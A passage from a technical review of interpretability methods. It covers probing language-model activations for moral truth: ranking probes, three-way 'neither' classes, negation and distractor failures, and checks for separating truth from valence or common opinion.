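The simplest ranking probe keeps the CCS loss and changes only the input texts. The question "Is returning a lost wallet better than taking the stairs?" forms an ordinary contrast pair when followed by "Yes" in one text and "No" in the other. Exactly one answer is right even if the two acts are equally good, because the answer is then "No". A short list supplies plenty of training data, since eight items form 28 pairs. However, the language model has to process every pair separately.

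The other versions process each item only once, in a sentence such as "The size of China is" followed by a blank. The probe turns the activation at the blank into a score between 0 and 1, and the loss compares the scores of different items. The CCS loss doesn't suit these scores because it pushes one item in every pair toward 0 and the other toward 1, which is impossible for all the pairs among three or more items.

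Stoehr and colleagues therefore tried losses that leave room in the middle. If two items score *a* and *b*, the margin loss is

min(max(0, a − b + m), max(0, b − a + m))

where *m* is a margin chosen in advance. This simplifies to max(0, m − |a − b|), so the loss is zero whenever the two scores differ by at least *m*, whichever is higher. The triplet loss adds a third item, the anchor, with score *c*. The anchor has to be closer to one of the two items than to the other by at least *m*:

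max(0, m − | |a − c| − |b − c| |)

The last version ranks a whole list at once. It uses one direction with a separate constant for each rank, and each output estimates whether an item has reached that rank. For four acts, the ideal outputs are:

| Act | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| returning a lost wallet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| holding a door for someone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
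| taking the stairs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| stealing a bicycle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The loss pushes every output towards 0 or 1 and the column totals towards 4, 3, 2 and 1.

Neutral acts cause a new problem because these losses penalise ties. Two neutral acts with the same score have the largest possible margin loss, and the listwise loss requires every act to have its own rank. Without the penalty, a probe could give every act the same score. Stoehr and colleagues left out all lists with ties, and someone ranking acts would have to do the same or include at most one neutral act in each list.

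The triplet loss also penalises some good rankings. Suppose a probe gives the four acts scores of 0.95, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.10, and the margin is 0.1. The margin loss is zero for every pair. Taking the stairs, at 0.55, is 0.40 away from returning the wallet and 0.45 away from stealing the bicycle. With the stairs as the anchor, these distances differ by only 0.05, so the triplet loss is 0.05. A neutral act halfway between a good one and a bad one would have the largest loss.

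As with CCS, the loss alone doesn't determine the correct ranking. Shuffling the four scores among the acts leaves the margin loss at zero, so all 24 orders minimize it.

#### How well it worked

The experiments covered 1,278 lists in six datasets. Of these, 805 were lists of product reviews, and 38 were lists of adjectives such as "small" and "tiny", which the probe had to order by intensity. On two small models, DeBERTa (100 million parameters) and GPT-2 (124 million), CCR did better than prompting. On MPT-7B (7 billion), it did about as well or slightly better. The triplet loss gave the best results on average, even though it penalizes even spacing.

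These results are easy to overrate because the main experiments trained and tested each probe on the same list. The evaluation also treated a ranking from worst to best as equal to one from best to worst. If the experimenters chose the better direction separately for each list, a random ordering of five items would put 66% of pairs in the right order on average. In a further experiment, probes trained on some lists also worked on others, particularly for adjectives and reviews, where the lists resemble each other. That is encouraging for evaluative language, but the models are small and old, and none of the lists contained moral judgements.

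### From a ranking to verdicts

A ranking says nothing about which acts are good. The next table applies three different rules to the scores from the example.

| Act | Score | "Good" from 0.65, "bad" up to 0.30 | "Good" from 0.80, "bad" up to 0.30 | One cut-off at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| returning a lost wallet | 0.95 | good | good | good |
| holding a door for someone | 0.70 | good | neither | good |
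| taking the stairs | 0.55 | neither | neither | good |
| stealing a bicycle | 0.10 | bad | bad | bad |

More comparisons can't settle which rule is right, because the margin and triplet losses depend only on differences between scores. Lowering all four scores by 0.08 leaves both losses unchanged but moves holding a door from 0.70 to 0.62, below the first cut-off for "good". The scores are also relative to the list, so using a cut-off taken from another list might classify the least serious of four crimes as good.

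The cut-offs therefore have to come from outside the ranking, most obviously from labelled acts. If we know that holding the door was good, taking the stairs was neither and stealing the bicycle was bad, the cut-off for "good" must lie between 0.55 and 0.70, and the one for "bad" between 0.10 and 0.55. The second range is wide, so an act with a score of 0.30 could still be bad or neutral. The most useful labels are for acts close to a cut-off, but those are also the acts people disagree about. Changing the comparison class would require new labels.

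Reward models, which learn from human comparisons to score a chatbot's responses, have the same problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that such a score shows which response is better, not whether either is good. One remedy is to let raters reject every response. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) builds this "outside option" into the reward model and gives it a score of zero, so a positive score means "good enough". The zero point varies with the prompt, much as the standard for "good" varies with the comparison class. An outside option for acts would supply only one cut-off, but "good" and "bad" each need their own.

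A study of language models' own preferences also needed more than comparisons to find zero, the point that separates positive values from negative ones. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes how Ren and colleagues had models compare pairs of conversations and say which made them "more happy / less sad". From these choices they estimated an average value for each conversation and a standard deviation, which measures how variable the model's valuation is. Linear probes on the activations of twelve models predicted the choices almost as well as the fitted values did (82.9% against 84.6%). The models also rated each conversation from 1 to 7, with 4 for "neither happy nor unhappy". Across 42 models, these ratings had an average correlation of only 0.47 with the comparisons, so a probe builder shouldn't assume that a model's ratings and comparisons imply the same scale.

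The probes in that study learned from the models' own choices rather than from human labels. This would also work for moral comparisons if the builder wants to know what the model prefers, not whether it is right. The standard deviation is a useful addition because a single score per act can only rank one act above another or make them equal, so it can't represent two acts that are on a par.

### Adding a "neither" class

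Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that probes need a third class because models encounter many statements they know nothing about. Their definitions depend on how strongly the model's internal knowledge supports a statement S:

- S is true if the support for S reaches a threshold.
- S is false if the support for "not S" reaches a threshold.
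- S is neither if the support for both falls short.

Unlike CCS, their probe learns from labelled examples of all three classes. It also reads every token of a statement, not just the last one. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" becomes true only at "Latvia", and they think it unsafe to assume that the model carries this information forward to the full stop. They call the method sAwMIL, for Sparse-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning. For each class, training has three stages:

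1. Fit a linear classifier that treats each statement as a bag of tokens and looks for the tokens that best distinguish this class from the other two.
2. Relabel the tokens. Only high-scoring tokens in the final part of a statement, such as "Latvia", count as examples of the class.
3. Train an ordinary linear classifier on the relabelled tokens.

A further step combines the "true", "false" and "neither" classifiers into three probabilities. Conformal prediction then uses labelled examples to turn these probabilities into a set of possible labels that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. A set with two labels means the prediction is uncertain.

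They built three datasets, with both affirmative and negated statements. The "neither" statements use invented names, which no model should have seen in training.

| Dataset | True | False | Neither | Example of "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City Locations | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. |
| Medical Indications | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia. |
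| Word Definitions | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging. |

The tests covered 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also let three true-or-false probes answer "neither" by counting a statement as "neither" whenever conformal prediction did not return exactly one label. These probes still often confidently classified statements about invented things as true or false. Looking for outputs near 0.5 is therefore a poor way to find statements the model knows nothing about. Prompting also did badly, because models tended to overuse one answer. sAwMIL transferred best to datasets it had not trained on.

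They also pushed activations along each probe's "true" direction and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct ending than the probability of a random ending. On a standardised scale, the effect was 0.439 for sAwMIL and 0.155 for the simplest true-or-false probe. Another true-or-false probe reached 0.411, so sAwMIL's advantage was small.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that truth and falsehood are not simple opposites in the activations, because the "true" and "false" directions have a cosine similarity above −1. We think the way they trained the probe could explain this. The "true" classifier separates true statements from false ones and from "neither" ones, and the "false" classifier does the equivalent. Suppose true statements lie at 1 and false ones at −1 on a single axis, so that they are exact opposites, and "neither" statements lie at distance *y* to one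 side of the midpoint. If each direction runs from the average of the other two classes to the class itself, the cosine similarity is

(y² − 9) / (y² + 9)

This is −1 when *y* is 0 and rises to 0 when *y* is 3, although the positions of truth and falsehood stay the same. The result is good evidence for a third signal but weak evidence that truth and falsehood have separate axes.

### Neutral, unknown and without truth value

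Calling an act "neither good nor bad" is different from calling a statement "neither true nor false". The table shows this difference by classifying "It was good" using the definitions from the Trilemma study.

| Situation | Example | "It was good" | "It is not the case that it was good" | Class of "It was good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | taking the stairs | false | true | false |
| Unknown | something a stranger did last Tuesday | true or false, but the model can't tell which | the opposite | neither |
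| Without truth value | any moral statement, according to early expressivists | no truth value | no truth value | neither |

A model that has enough information about what taking the stairs involves has plenty of support for "It is not the case that taking the stairs was good". A three-way probe should therefore classify "Taking the stairs was good" as false. Training the probe to label such statements about neutral acts "neither" would make it confuse clearly false statements with statements the model has too little information to classify.

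Applying the probe to both "good" and "bad" solves this. A neutral act gets "false" twice, and an act of unknown value gets "neither" twice. If the model has information that the stranger did no harm, but none about whether the stranger did anything admirable, "good" gets "neither" and "bad" gets "false". A true-or-false probe has no separate output for this last case. The earlier triple of "good", "neither" and "bad" classifies acts, so its "neither" means neutral, but it has no class for "unknown".

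No combination of these outputs separates unknown statements from statements without a truth value, but adding information to the prompt might. If a prompt describes in detail what the stranger did, an unknown statement should become true or false, and a statement without a truth value should not. Nobody appears to have tried this with a three-way probe.

The meaning of the third class in the Trilemma datasets is unclear. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use invented names as a substitute for facts a model never learned, and say this substitute needs further validation. But a model may represent Staakess, an invented place, as nonexistent rather than unfamiliar. On Aristotle's view of empty names, "Staakess is located in Marbate" would then be false and its negation true. The probe might also respond to how strange the words are. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say contested claims belong in the third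 class too, but their data contain none.

Later work from the same group, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025), shows that the class is mixed. It divides the class into statements about well-known fictional things, such as the city of Bikini Bottom, and statements about newly invented ones. The researchers tested 21 models with one group treated as true, either by retraining the probe with changed labels or by putting 100 such statements in the prompt. They then counted how many facts the probes or models stopped classifying as true. Invented statements generally displaced more facts than fictional ones. With prompts, the share displaced was often above 50%. If two kinds of "neither" statement about cities and medicines behave so differently, a probe trained on either can't be assumed to recognise a contested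 moral claim.

### Different kinds of untruth in the activations

"Stealing a bicycle was good" is false because the act was bad, while "taking the stairs was good" is false because the act was neutral. A probe builder would like to know whether a model's activations distinguish these two kinds of falsehood. The closest evidence is about impossible and nonsensical statements.

In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of event: probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) and inconceivable (with yesterday). For each pair of categories, they averaged the difference between the activations of matched sentences to get a direction. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions classified sentences from other datasets at least as well as the model's sentence probabilities did, and sometimes much better.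 The directions were related to different features, such as how likely people found an event or how easily they could picture it, which suggests more than one scale of plausibility, although a single scale could produce part of the classification result.

Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, looked for differences between contradictions, paradoxes and open conceptual puzzles in the activations of Gemma 3 4B. The 85 texts came from 17 philosophical cases, each with three rewordings and a coherent counterpart. A linear probe distinguished coherent texts from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, against 0.54 for a classifier that used only text length. But the activations did not form a separate cluster for each category, and the model classified 58 of the 85 texts as paradoxes. Lee interprets this as a general signal that something is wrong with a statement, with less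 information about what is wrong. The study had no category for ordinary falsehoods, so it can't show whether falsehood and impossibility have different directions. It also used only one small model, and every coherent text was a counterpart written for comparison.

Together, these studies make it plausible that activations distinguish a false statement from a nonsensical one. They don't show whether activations distinguish the falsehood about the bicycle from the one about the stairs, so anyone building the probe would have to test that directly.

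#### Borderline and graded statements

Lepori and colleagues also found that people disagreed most about sentences that lay between the clusters for two categories. Activations can therefore carry information about borderline cases. A probe builder could check whether "holding a door was good" also falls between clear truths and clear falsehoods.

Other recent studies measured models' outputs. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) asked Claude Haiku to turn vague words of intensity into numbers. The numbers kept the broad order of the words but lost the finer distinctions, and they depended more on the current settings the model was adjusting than on the choice of word. In *VAQUUM* (2025), models that process both images and text partly followed people's ratings of how well words like "few" and "many" fit a picture. Both results favour a ranking with a few broad levels over one that depends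 on small differences in score.

For contested claims, it may help to score the case for a statement and the case against it separately. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) prompts a model to judge separately whether it can verify a statement and whether it can refute it. The statement counts as unknown if the model can do neither, and as conflicting if it can do both. In *Breaking the Chains of Probability*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) found similar patterns in older GPT models, which gave a sentence about a moral conflict middling scores for both truth and falsity. This is weak evidence, because they used only one sentence per category and a prompt that invited such answers.

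### Choosing a probe

Ranking acts from better to worse doesn't suit statements about what is required. Donating a kidney to a stranger is better than repaying a debt, and repaying a debt is better than taking the stairs. But only repaying the debt is required, so no cut-off on the scale separates required acts from optional ones. Pairs such as "you must" and "it is not the case that you must" avoid this problem.

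Three-way probes trained on facts may not transfer to moral statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that truth directions are reliable mainly when a model only has to recall a fact, and become unreliable when it must work out intermediate results. Judging a familiar type of theft may be close to recall, but weighing a kind lie against an honest answer probably isn't. The builder should therefore include some moral statements among the labelled examples.

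| What the builder wants to know | Suitable probe | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Was the act good, bad or neither? | CCS on "good" and on "bad", each paired with "It is not the case that…" | none for training; a few known statements to check which end means "true" |
| How good was the act, and does it count as good? | a ranking probe with two cut-offs | one known comparison for the direction; acts on both sides of each cut-off, for each comparison class |
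| Which of two acts was better? | CCS on "Is A better than B?", or single scores if there are no ties | one known comparison for the direction |
| Must, may or must someone not do it? | CCS on "must" and on "must not", each paired with "It is not the case that…" | none for training; a few known requirements to check which end means "true" |
| Does the model have a verdict at all? | a three-way probe on "good" and on "bad" | true, false and unknown statements, including moral ones |
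| Is the claim contested? | separate scores for support and opposition (untested as a probe) | settled, unknown and contested claims |

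## Checking whether a probe found truth, valence or something else

A probe with a low loss on evaluative statements may have found the direction along which the model represents truth, or it may have found valence, common opinion or an incidental feature of the wording. The loss can't be used to distinguish these possibilities.

### Why a low loss proves little

As described earlier, every way of dividing the questions into two groups has a perfect CCS solution. Real probes are never perfect, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem for imperfect ones. With the symmetric confidence loss, replacing both of a probe's outputs with one minus their value on any set of questions leaves the total loss the same. For example, changing the outputs from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.1, 0.8) changes the verdict from "Yes" to "No". The sums are 1.1 and 0.9, so the consistency loss is 0.01 either way. The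 confidence loss also stays at 0.01, because the most extreme output is still 0.1 away from 0 or 1.

These theorems show that wrong probes with a low loss exist, but not that a single direction can produce them or that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, mainly on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. One was the "Banana" and "Shed" test described earlier. A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice to each prompt about a film review. The prompt introduced her as an expert whom everyone copies, but her opinion was positive or negative at random. CCS then predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. In T5-FLAN-XXL, a model with extra training in following instructions, the effect was equally clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

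In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice's outlook in general terms without giving her opinion of any particular item. Almost half of the CCS probes still predicted her opinion on items about companies, but did fairly well on other items. This result is less certain than the others because *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* reports a failed attempt to reproduce it on three other models.

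Simpler methods with no consistency loss also learned the random word and Alice's stated opinion. One takes the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that all these methods find whichever feature is most prominent. Moral text is full of reported opinions ("everyone at the party thought I was rude"), so a probe trained on it could easily learn what the people in the text think.

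### How a distractor survives mean-centring

A direction that detected only the word "Banana" would have a high consistency loss, because the word appears in both texts of a pair and both would get the same score. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* offers an explanation for how CCS can still learn "Banana". Models often have a separate direction for a combination of two features, such as "the label is 'positive' and the last word is 'Banana', or the label is 'negative' and the last word is 'Shed'". The table gives this combined feature a value of 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent.

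| Last word | Label | Combined feature | After ordinary centring | After centring within each cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | positive | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Banana | negative | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Shed | positive | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Shed | negative | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each label has an average of 0.5, so ordinary centring doesn't remove the feature, which still takes opposite values in every pair. Cluster normalization, the remedy in the last column, averages the two activations in each pair, groups similar averages into clusters, and then centres and rescales the "positive" and "negative" texts separately within each cluster. In tests on Mistral-7B with random words added to film reviews, this raised the average accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77, compared with 0.94 for logistic regression with labels.

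Cluster normalization is riskier for evaluative pairs. The average of "returning the wallet was good" and "returning the wallet was bad" contains information about the act, so the clusters might separate good acts from bad ones. In a cluster of good acts, the "good" statement in each pair is true and the "bad" one is false, so centring within that cluster would remove the truth difference along with the distractor. This evidently didn't happen with the film reviews, probably because the random words were more prominent than the sentiment. Before using the method, a builder should read a sample from each cluster and check that it contains good, bad and neutral acts.

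### What negation tests can show

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested whether probes still work when a statement contains "not". They trained small neural networks on labeled activations from LLaMA 30B. On plain scientific facts from a dataset left out of training, these probes were right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were right 37% to 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored "not" would have scored about 18%. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60% when the training data also included the plain versions of those facts and 550 negated statements about companies.

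Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had learned something that merely correlates with truth in the training data. The probes may have learned whether people commonly believe a statement, a possibility that Schouten and colleagues mention when summarizing this criticism.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, reply that the failures come from the language model, not the probe. They trained four types of probe on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B and on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and succeeded on all six with the instruction-tuned version of the 70B model. From Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards, the type of probe made almost no difference. These results are good evidence that the model matters, but the standard for success was generous,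 since a probe only had to rank a random true statement above a random false one more than half the time.

Training data matters too. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler showed in *Truth is universal* (2024) that probes fail on negation because truth takes up more than one direction. Let *t* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *s* be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then roughly

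t·G + t·s·P

where G is a general truth direction and P is a direction whose meaning reverses when the statement contains "not". A probe trained only on plain statements learns G + P. If G and P are at right angles, its score is

t(|G|² + s|P|²)

For negated statements, *s* is −1, so the probe classifies true ones as false whenever P is longer than G. Training on plain and negated statements together can isolate G. Bürger and colleagues' classifier reached 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies.

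*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) measured the size of this reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to plain statements ranked a true statement above a false one 98.1% of the time for plain statements, but only 7.9% of the time for negated ones. The general direction reached 95.4% on the negated ones. The truth directions for plain and negated statements had a cosine similarity of −0.415. If those two directions have equal length, P is about 1.6 times as long as G. Even a small model can therefore contain a usable truth direction that a probe trained on plain statements misses.

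A probe trained on "X was good" and "X was bad" has no negated statements in its training data, so it might fail on "X was not good" even if it tracks truth rather than valence. This is another reason to train on statements paired with their "It is not the case that…" versions.

Vicidomini's results also contain three warnings for methods that don't use labels:

- When pairs of plain statements and pairs of negated statements were pooled, the strongest direction was almost exactly P (cosine 0.959) and had little in common with G (0.157).
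- In a pool of eight kinds of fact, the strongest direction nearly matched the truth direction for a single kind, the one about continents (cosine 0.99). That direction ran opposite to the truth directions for facts about languages. A moral dataset that mixes crimes with table manners could go wrong in the same way.
- Choosing the best of many layers makes a useless probe look better than it is. With randomly swapped labels, the best layer still ranked true above false 58.8% of the time on average, and above 66.4% in one run out of twenty.

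The study covers only models with roughly 3 billion parameters or fewer, so the sizes of these effects may differ in larger models.

### A sentiment direction in COPA

The closest evidence that valence can displace truth comes from COPA, a dataset that presents an event with two possible causes or effects and asks which is more likely. CCS averaged only 59% on it with Llama-2-7b. To find out why, Schouten and Bloem used a method that returns a ranked list of directions instead of just one. It rates each direction by

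variance of the difference − variances of the two sides = −2 × covariance of the two sides

This number is large when the two scores in a pair tend to be opposite and far from zero. The method returns the eigenvectors of a matrix as its directions, and each direction's rating is the corresponding eigenvalue.

If the pairs differ in only one feature, one eigenvalue should stand out. This happened with the Amazon reviews, where CCS was also reliable. COPA had two large eigenvalues. The eigenvalues were spread more evenly in SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and CCS gave very different results there from run to run.

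Schouten and Bloem then read the COPA items with the most extreme scores on the top direction. For "A man cut in front of me in the long line", the continuation "I confronted him" scored 2.3 and "I smiled at him" scored −2.9. Unpleasant continuations scored high and pleasant ones low, whether or not they were the likelier choice. The second direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best CCS run (68%). They identified sentiment by reading examples, and 70% is not very accurate, but the result shows that the most consistent direction in a dataset can track sentiment while a less consistent one tracks truth.

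The eigenvalues would be less helpful for pairs like "the act was good" and "the act was bad". Take the ten acts from the earlier example, with three good, four neutral and three bad, and suppose the model represents truth and valence along two directions at right angles. With the centred scores given there, the method has to find the eigenvectors of

| | Truth | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.72 | 1.2 |
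| Valence | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The eigenvalues are 2.18 and −0.26, so only one is large. Its direction mixes truth and valence (cosine similarities of 0.63 and 0.77) because the two features agree on every clear case. In COPA they varied separately, so both appeared in the list. A single large eigenvalue therefore doesn't show that an evaluative probe has found truth.

### Context that should make no difference

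Schouten and colleagues tested whether a probe's output depends on the relevance of the text placed before a statement. They compared the effect of a relevant premise with that of an unrelated premise or a string of random characters. For probes trained on Llama-2-7b without premises, the irrelevant text often changed the output about as much as the relevant premise did. For probes trained with premises, the irrelevant text still had roughly 40% to 80% of the relevant premise's effect.

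The same method can help detect valence. A builder could put a gloomy but irrelevant sentence, such as "It had rained all week and the shops were shut", before "taking the stairs was good". Almost any added text changes the output, so the builder should compare the result with that of an equally irrelevant sentence that isn't gloomy. If only the gloomy sentence lowers the output, the probe is probably responding to valence.

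### Six checks, in order

Valence can mislead a probe in two ways. The probe might respond to how favourable the text sounds, so that "kindness is good" scores higher than "cruelty is bad". It might also respond to how well the evaluative word fits, as the valence direction does in the ten-act example. The two possibilities need different checks. The table shows what a probe would do if it tracked truth, either kind of valence, or common opinion.

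| Check | Truth | Favourable text | Fit of the word | Common opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Cruelty is bad" compared with "cruelty is good" | higher | lower | higher | higher |
| 2. "Taking the stairs was good", on a scale from false (0) to true (1) | 0 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | 0 |
| 3. "B is worse than A" compared with "A is better than B" | same | lower | same | same |
| 4. "Taking the stairs was not good" compared with "…was bad" | higher | similar | similar | higher |
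| 5. Popular misconceptions about facts | false | no pattern | no pattern | true |
| 6. Pushing activations along the direction | changes factual and evaluative answers | changes mainly evaluative answers | changes mainly evaluative answers | changes answers about what people think |

#### 1. Cross truth with valence

"Cruelty is bad" is true and contains an unfavourable word, while "cruelty is good" is false and contains a favourable one. The builder needs statements covering all four combinations of truth and valence. These average probe outputs are invented.

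| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "good" | "kindness is good": 0.90 | "cruelty is good": 0.55 |
| Contains "bad" | "cruelty is bad": 0.60 | "kindness is bad": 0.15 |

Three differences can be worked out from the four cells:

- *Truth.* True statements average 0.75 and false ones 0.35, a difference of 0.40.
- *The evaluative word.* Statements with "good" average 0.725 and those with "bad" 0.375, a difference of 0.35.
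- *The act.* Statements about kindness average 0.525 and those about cruelty 0.575, a difference of −0.05.

This probe responds almost as strongly to the word "good" or "bad" as to truth. With a cut-off of 0.5, it wrongly classifies "cruelty is good" as true. It would have scored perfectly on a test that contained only "kindness is good" and "kindness is bad".

The builder shouldn't centre the "good" and "bad" statements separately for this check, because that would remove the effect of the word. The pooled centring suggested earlier avoids this.

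A larger design could follow *Value Entanglement* (2026), which used 17 actions, from very immoral to very moral, each written in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. Moral and grammatical quality therefore vary independently across the 68 sentences, and people's ratings confirmed that the sentences differed as intended. The study crossed two kinds of value and collected ratings from models, but the same design would work for truth and valence.

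#### 2. Include neutral cases

The 2×2 table can't separate truth from fit, because "bad" fits cruelty well and "cruelty is bad" is also true. Neutral cases can. For each evaluative word, the builder should calculate

(neutral score − false score) / (true score − false score)

using average scores before the sigmoid. The result is 0 if "taking the stairs was good" scores the same as "stealing a bicycle was good", and 0.5 if it lies halfway between a false statement and a true one. Mean-centring doesn't affect the result, since it shifts all the statements with the same word equally. The mixed direction from the ten-act calculation gives 0.27.

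A value near 0 is good evidence against linear valence, but a value near 0.5 is ambiguous because the model might be unsure about the act. Using acts that are clearly neutral reduces this problem. The builder should report the outputs for "good" and "bad" separately, as well as the combined prediction.

#### 3. Swap opposites

The statements "parking badly is better than stealing a bicycle" and "stealing a bicycle is worse than parking badly" are equivalent, so a probe for truth should give them the same output. If the version with "worse" consistently scores lower, the probe is responding to that word.

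#### 4. Compare "not good" with "bad"

If an act is neutral, the statement "it is not good" is true and "it is bad" is false. A truth probe should separate the two statements, whereas a probe for fit should place both near the middle.

However, equal scores don't prove that the probe has found valence. The model may interpret "not good" as "bad", as people often do, or the probe may have learned a direction that reverses when a statement contains "not". To rule out the reversal, the builder should first test the probe on factual negations such as "cats are not reptiles". If the probe passes, the builder can test the other explanation with "It is not the case that taking the stairs was good", which people are less likely to hear as a polite way of saying "bad".

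#### 5. Test transfer to factual statements

A truth probe should separate "smallpox killed millions of people" from "everyone in the world has enough to eat", even though the true statement is the unpleasant one. Common misconceptions, such as "people use only ten per cent of their brains", help separate truth from common opinion. The builder should keep only misconceptions that the model rejects when asked directly, because otherwise the probe may be picking up the model's own mistake.

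A failure on this check is hard to interpret. Vicidomini's results suggest that truth directions differ between kinds of fact, so a probe might track truth for moral statements but fail on statements about medicine.

Testing a probe on factual misconceptions also doesn't show whether it follows common opinion on moral questions. A builder can test this by adding a sentence like "Everyone at the office thought Tom was wrong", as Farquhar and colleagues did with Alice's opinion. Other people's opinions can be real evidence in a difficult case, so the test should use clear cases. If the added sentence makes the probe classify "returning the wallet was good" as false, the probe is following opinion.

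#### 6. Intervene on the direction

An intervention can test whether the model uses a direction, while the other checks only show what the direction correlates with. Schouten and colleagues moved the activations of a premise in Llama-2-13b towards "false". The output for a statement that followed from the premise fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the output for statements that contradicted the premise rose. We would expect both changes if the model uses the direction when it draws inferences.

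A builder can repeat this test with premises that have no valence, such as "the box is empty" followed by "there is no ball in the box". A valence direction should have little effect on these premises. The comparison should include a random direction of the same length, because any large change to a model's activations can disturb it.

An effect on moral answers alone would be weak evidence of what the probe found. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) compared moral phrases with phrases about prudence, manners, taste and evidence, and with descriptions in which nobody's conduct was judged. In all 14 models tested, adding a single direction shifted all these judgements alike. The direction wasn't a truth probe, but the result shows that a direction that changes moral answers may represent evaluation in general. If truth and valence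 share one axis, as Lu and colleagues argue, pushing along it will change both factual and evaluative answers, so this check can't separate truth from valence.

### Which checks have researchers run?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run all six checks, or even the check with neutral cases, on a probe for moral statements. Polarity-Aware CCS compared negated with rephrased statements but did not vary truth and harmfulness independently.

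Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, came closest. They trained four copies of Qwen3-32B, each on documents that described users differently: as mostly helpful, exploitative, self-advancing or simply focused on their tasks. They then fitted a truth direction to labelled statements about cities and Spanish–English translations, including negated ones, and applied it to claims about why people use AI systems. In each copy, the claims from its own documents lay further towards "true" than the competing claims, and the pattern held under negation.

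This is a successful transfer from facts to value-laden claims, and valence can't easily explain it. The copy trained on documents about exploitative users rated unfavourable claims as more true, while the copy trained on documents about helpful users did the reverse. But the result doesn't separate what a model believes from what its training documents asserted. The claims also describe people's motives without calling anything good or bad, so the result doesn't show how explicit moral judgements score along a truth direction.

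*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found that probes for different moral concepts in OLMo-2 1B share a component that probes for unrelated concepts lack. Moral statements are also emotionally charged, so this component could be general evaluation or emotion. The paper identifies a control that would settle the question, a set of matched non-moral statements that differ in valence, but leaves it to future work.
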